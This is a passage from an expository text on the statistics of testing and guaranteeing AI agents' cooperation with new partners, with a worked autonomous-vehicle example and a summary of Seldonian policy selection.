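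t = √(ln(20)/(2n))

| Partners | Margin |
|---|---|
| **20** | 0.27 |
| **100** | 0.12 |
| **1,000** | 0.04 |

If a system averages 0.80 with 100 partners, the tester can claim an average of at least 0.68 for the population. With 20 partners, the tester can claim only at least 0.53 from the same average.

A requirement may instead limit the share of partners with which the system fails. If that share is p, the chance of no failures with n partners is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 30 partners, this chance is 5% when p is about 9.5%, so a perfect result is still consistent with a failure rate of almost one in ten. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is at most 5%, the tester needs 59 partners with no failures, 93 with one failure or 124 with two.

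As in trials with people, more games with the same partners don't solve this. If 20 partners play 100 games each, entering all 2,000 games in the formula gives a margin of 0.027, ten times too small. Suppose partners' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a single partner's games vary by 0.3. The standard error of the overall average is then

√(0.2²/n + 0.3²/(nm))

where m is the number of games per partner. With 20 partners, raising m from 10 to 1,000 reduces the error only from 0.049 to 0.045. Playing one game with each of 200 partners gives 0.025, with no more games than 20 partners playing ten each.

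The partners also have to be independent draws from the right population, as Loftin and colleagues assume in their 2024 paper. A hundred vehicles running one company's software may count as only one partner, and testing with a hundred random seeds of one algorithm supports a claim only about further seeds of that algorithm. Tasks have to be sampled in the same way. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that their 14 secret scenarios cover only part of the range of situations agents may face, and adding partners wouldn't extend that coverage.

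To make a claim about the cooperation gap, the tester must also estimate the locals' own score. Suppose 100 locals each work with the system and with another local who takes part in no other pairing. The difference between a local's two scores can range from −1 to 1, twice the range of a single score, so the margin doubles to 0.24. A full cross-play table of 100 locals has 4,950 pairings, but their results aren't independent because each local appears in 99 of them.

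Hoeffding's margin is wide because it allows for any distribution of scores. A margin based on Student's t, which uses the variation in the sample, is often much smaller. For 20 partners whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the t margin is 0.04, compared with 0.27 for Hoeffding's. But the t margin relies on the sample being typical. If one partner in 50 causes a disaster, a sample of 20 will include no such partner two times in three, and the small margin will then be misleading.

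### Choosing a policy from existing records

Testing several new policies with real partners can be slow or dangerous. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) instead choose among policies using records of earlier interactions. *Seldonian* methods return a policy only if the data show, with a stated confidence, that it stays within limits on undesirable behaviour. The developer supplies the records, the candidate policies, a list of policies that teammates might follow, and the limits.

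The method splits the records in two. It uses one part to estimate how the environment works and which listed policy best fits each teammate, and the other to estimate how each candidate would have done. If the robot in the records turned left 40% of the time and a candidate would do so 80% of the time, each left turn counts double. These weights multiply, so ten such steps give a weight of 1,024, and a few records can dominate the result. The method reduces this problem by predicting the outcome from its model of the teammates and environment, then correcting the prediction with the weighted records. If the model is wrong, the estimate is less precise but still right on average.

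Next, the method subtracts a margin from each estimate and rejects every candidate that might break a limit. It returns the remaining candidate with the highest estimated reward, or "No Solution" if none is left.

The margins account for the number of candidates by splitting the overall risk of error equally among them. With four candidates and an overall risk of 5%, each candidate's margin has a 1.25% risk. Developers who compare several versions of a system in an ordinary test should make the same adjustment, because the version that scores best may have been lucky. With 100 partners, the Hoeffding margin rises from 0.12 for one version to 0.17 for 20 versions.

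Zorzi and colleagues tested the method in three simulated tasks. In the simplest, picking the policy with the highest estimated reward broke the limit in 10–25% of runs, whereas their method never did. In a version of blackjack with a teammate, the method needed at least 5,000 recorded games to start returning policies. With Student's t and very few records, it occasionally returned a bad policy. In a foraging task, it found a policy about 75% of the time with 10,000 games and never returned an unreliable one.

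The guarantee assumes that teammates don't change and that their choices don't depend on which policy the system uses. It allows for teammates who react to the current situation, but not for ones who learn that the new robot always gives way. The experiments also used the same teammates as the records. Ten thousand games with one teammate can support a guarantee about that teammate, but not about a new one. A developer who wants a guarantee for new teammates needs records from many teammates and should count each teammate, not each game, as one data point.

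### A model guarantee

After testing its vehicles against the fleet requirement drafted earlier, the company could publish this invented guarantee:

> This guarantee covers people licensed to drive in the city, at junctions without lights where two to four vehicles meet, one of them ours, in daylight and dry weather. We tested version 4.2 of our software with 142 drivers drawn at random from the licence register. For 140 of them, the average delay over their first 20 such junctions with our vehicle was at most 7 seconds. A separate test showed that local drivers average at least 6 seconds with one another. We are 95% confident that, for at least 95% of drivers, the average delay over their first 20 junctions with our vehicle is at most one second longer than the local average. The guarantee ends after 12 months, when we change the driving software, or when untested automated vehicles exceed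 2% of the traffic at these junctions, whichever comes first. If our weekly checks show that too many drivers exceed the limit, our vehicles will avoid these junctions until we have repeated the test.

The confidence level has to cover two estimates, so each is allowed a 2.5% risk of error. A test with two failures therefore requires 142 drivers here instead of 124. The company measures each driver over a fixed number of junctions, so every driver either passes or fails, and it defines both results exactly in the guarantee.

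Random sampling is harder than it sounds because invited drivers can refuse. If only patient drivers accept, the result applies only to patient drivers. The company should therefore report how many people refused and try to find out how they differ from those who accepted.

The original requirement also said that no driver's average delay may exceed the local average by more than five seconds. No sample can support a requirement about every driver. Even if none of the 142 drivers exceeded that limit, up to about 2% of the city's drivers still could. The company has to enforce the limit through the design, for example by having its vehicle give way whenever another driver has waited too long. It also has to test its fallback of avoiding junctions, which is safe for the drivers there but may cause congestion elsewhere if the whole fleet does it at once.

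### When partners change

A developer can calculate how much a known change in the partner population could weaken a guarantee. If 10% of partners change, an average score between 0 and 1 can fall by at most 0.10, so a guaranteed average of 0.68 becomes 0.58. If 2% of partners change, a guarantee for 95% of partners still holds for at least 93%, which is why the model guarantee has a 2% limit.

This calculation assumes that the other partners stay the same, but they may change if they learn from the system. Drivers who discover that fleet vehicles always brake may start pulling out in front of them. Most of the population would then behave differently, even though it consists of the same people. The test covered only each driver's first 20 junctions, so it doesn't show how drivers will behave at their 200th. Longer tests help, but a partner can always change after the test ends, as the worst-case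 theory suggests.

A developer can look for these changes by recording the scores of both sides, how often each partner has met the system, and which software the partner runs. It also needs regular measurements of how the locals do with one another. Different causes tend to leave different patterns:

| Pattern in the records | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| **Scores fall even at first meetings** | The population or the tasks have changed |
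| **First meetings go as before, but later ones get worse** | Partners are adapting to the system |
| **Scores fall with one company's agents after an update** | Those agents have changed |
| **The system's score holds up while its partners' scores fall** | The system is taking advantage of its partners |
| **The system does as well as before, but the locals now do better together** | The locals have found a better convention |

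Some partners will stop dealing with the system, and their last bad experience may be the only sign. Scores can rise once the unhappiest partners have left, so the developer should also count how many partners stop coming back.

Monitoring needs an alarm threshold. Suppose the fleet checks 200 new drivers a week and the guarantee allows a failure rate of 5%, or ten drivers a week on average. If the true rate were 5%, an alarm set to go off at 18 or more failures would do so by chance about once in 83 weeks. If the true rate doubled to 10%, it would go off in roughly 70% of weeks. A lower threshold would detect smaller increases but cause more false alarms.

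Weekly checks are too slow to protect the partner in the current interaction. In a long interaction, the system can instead use the regret threshold from Loftin and colleagues' fallback strategy. At a junction, the vehicle needs a simpler rule, such as stopping when another driver does something the vehicle didn't predict.
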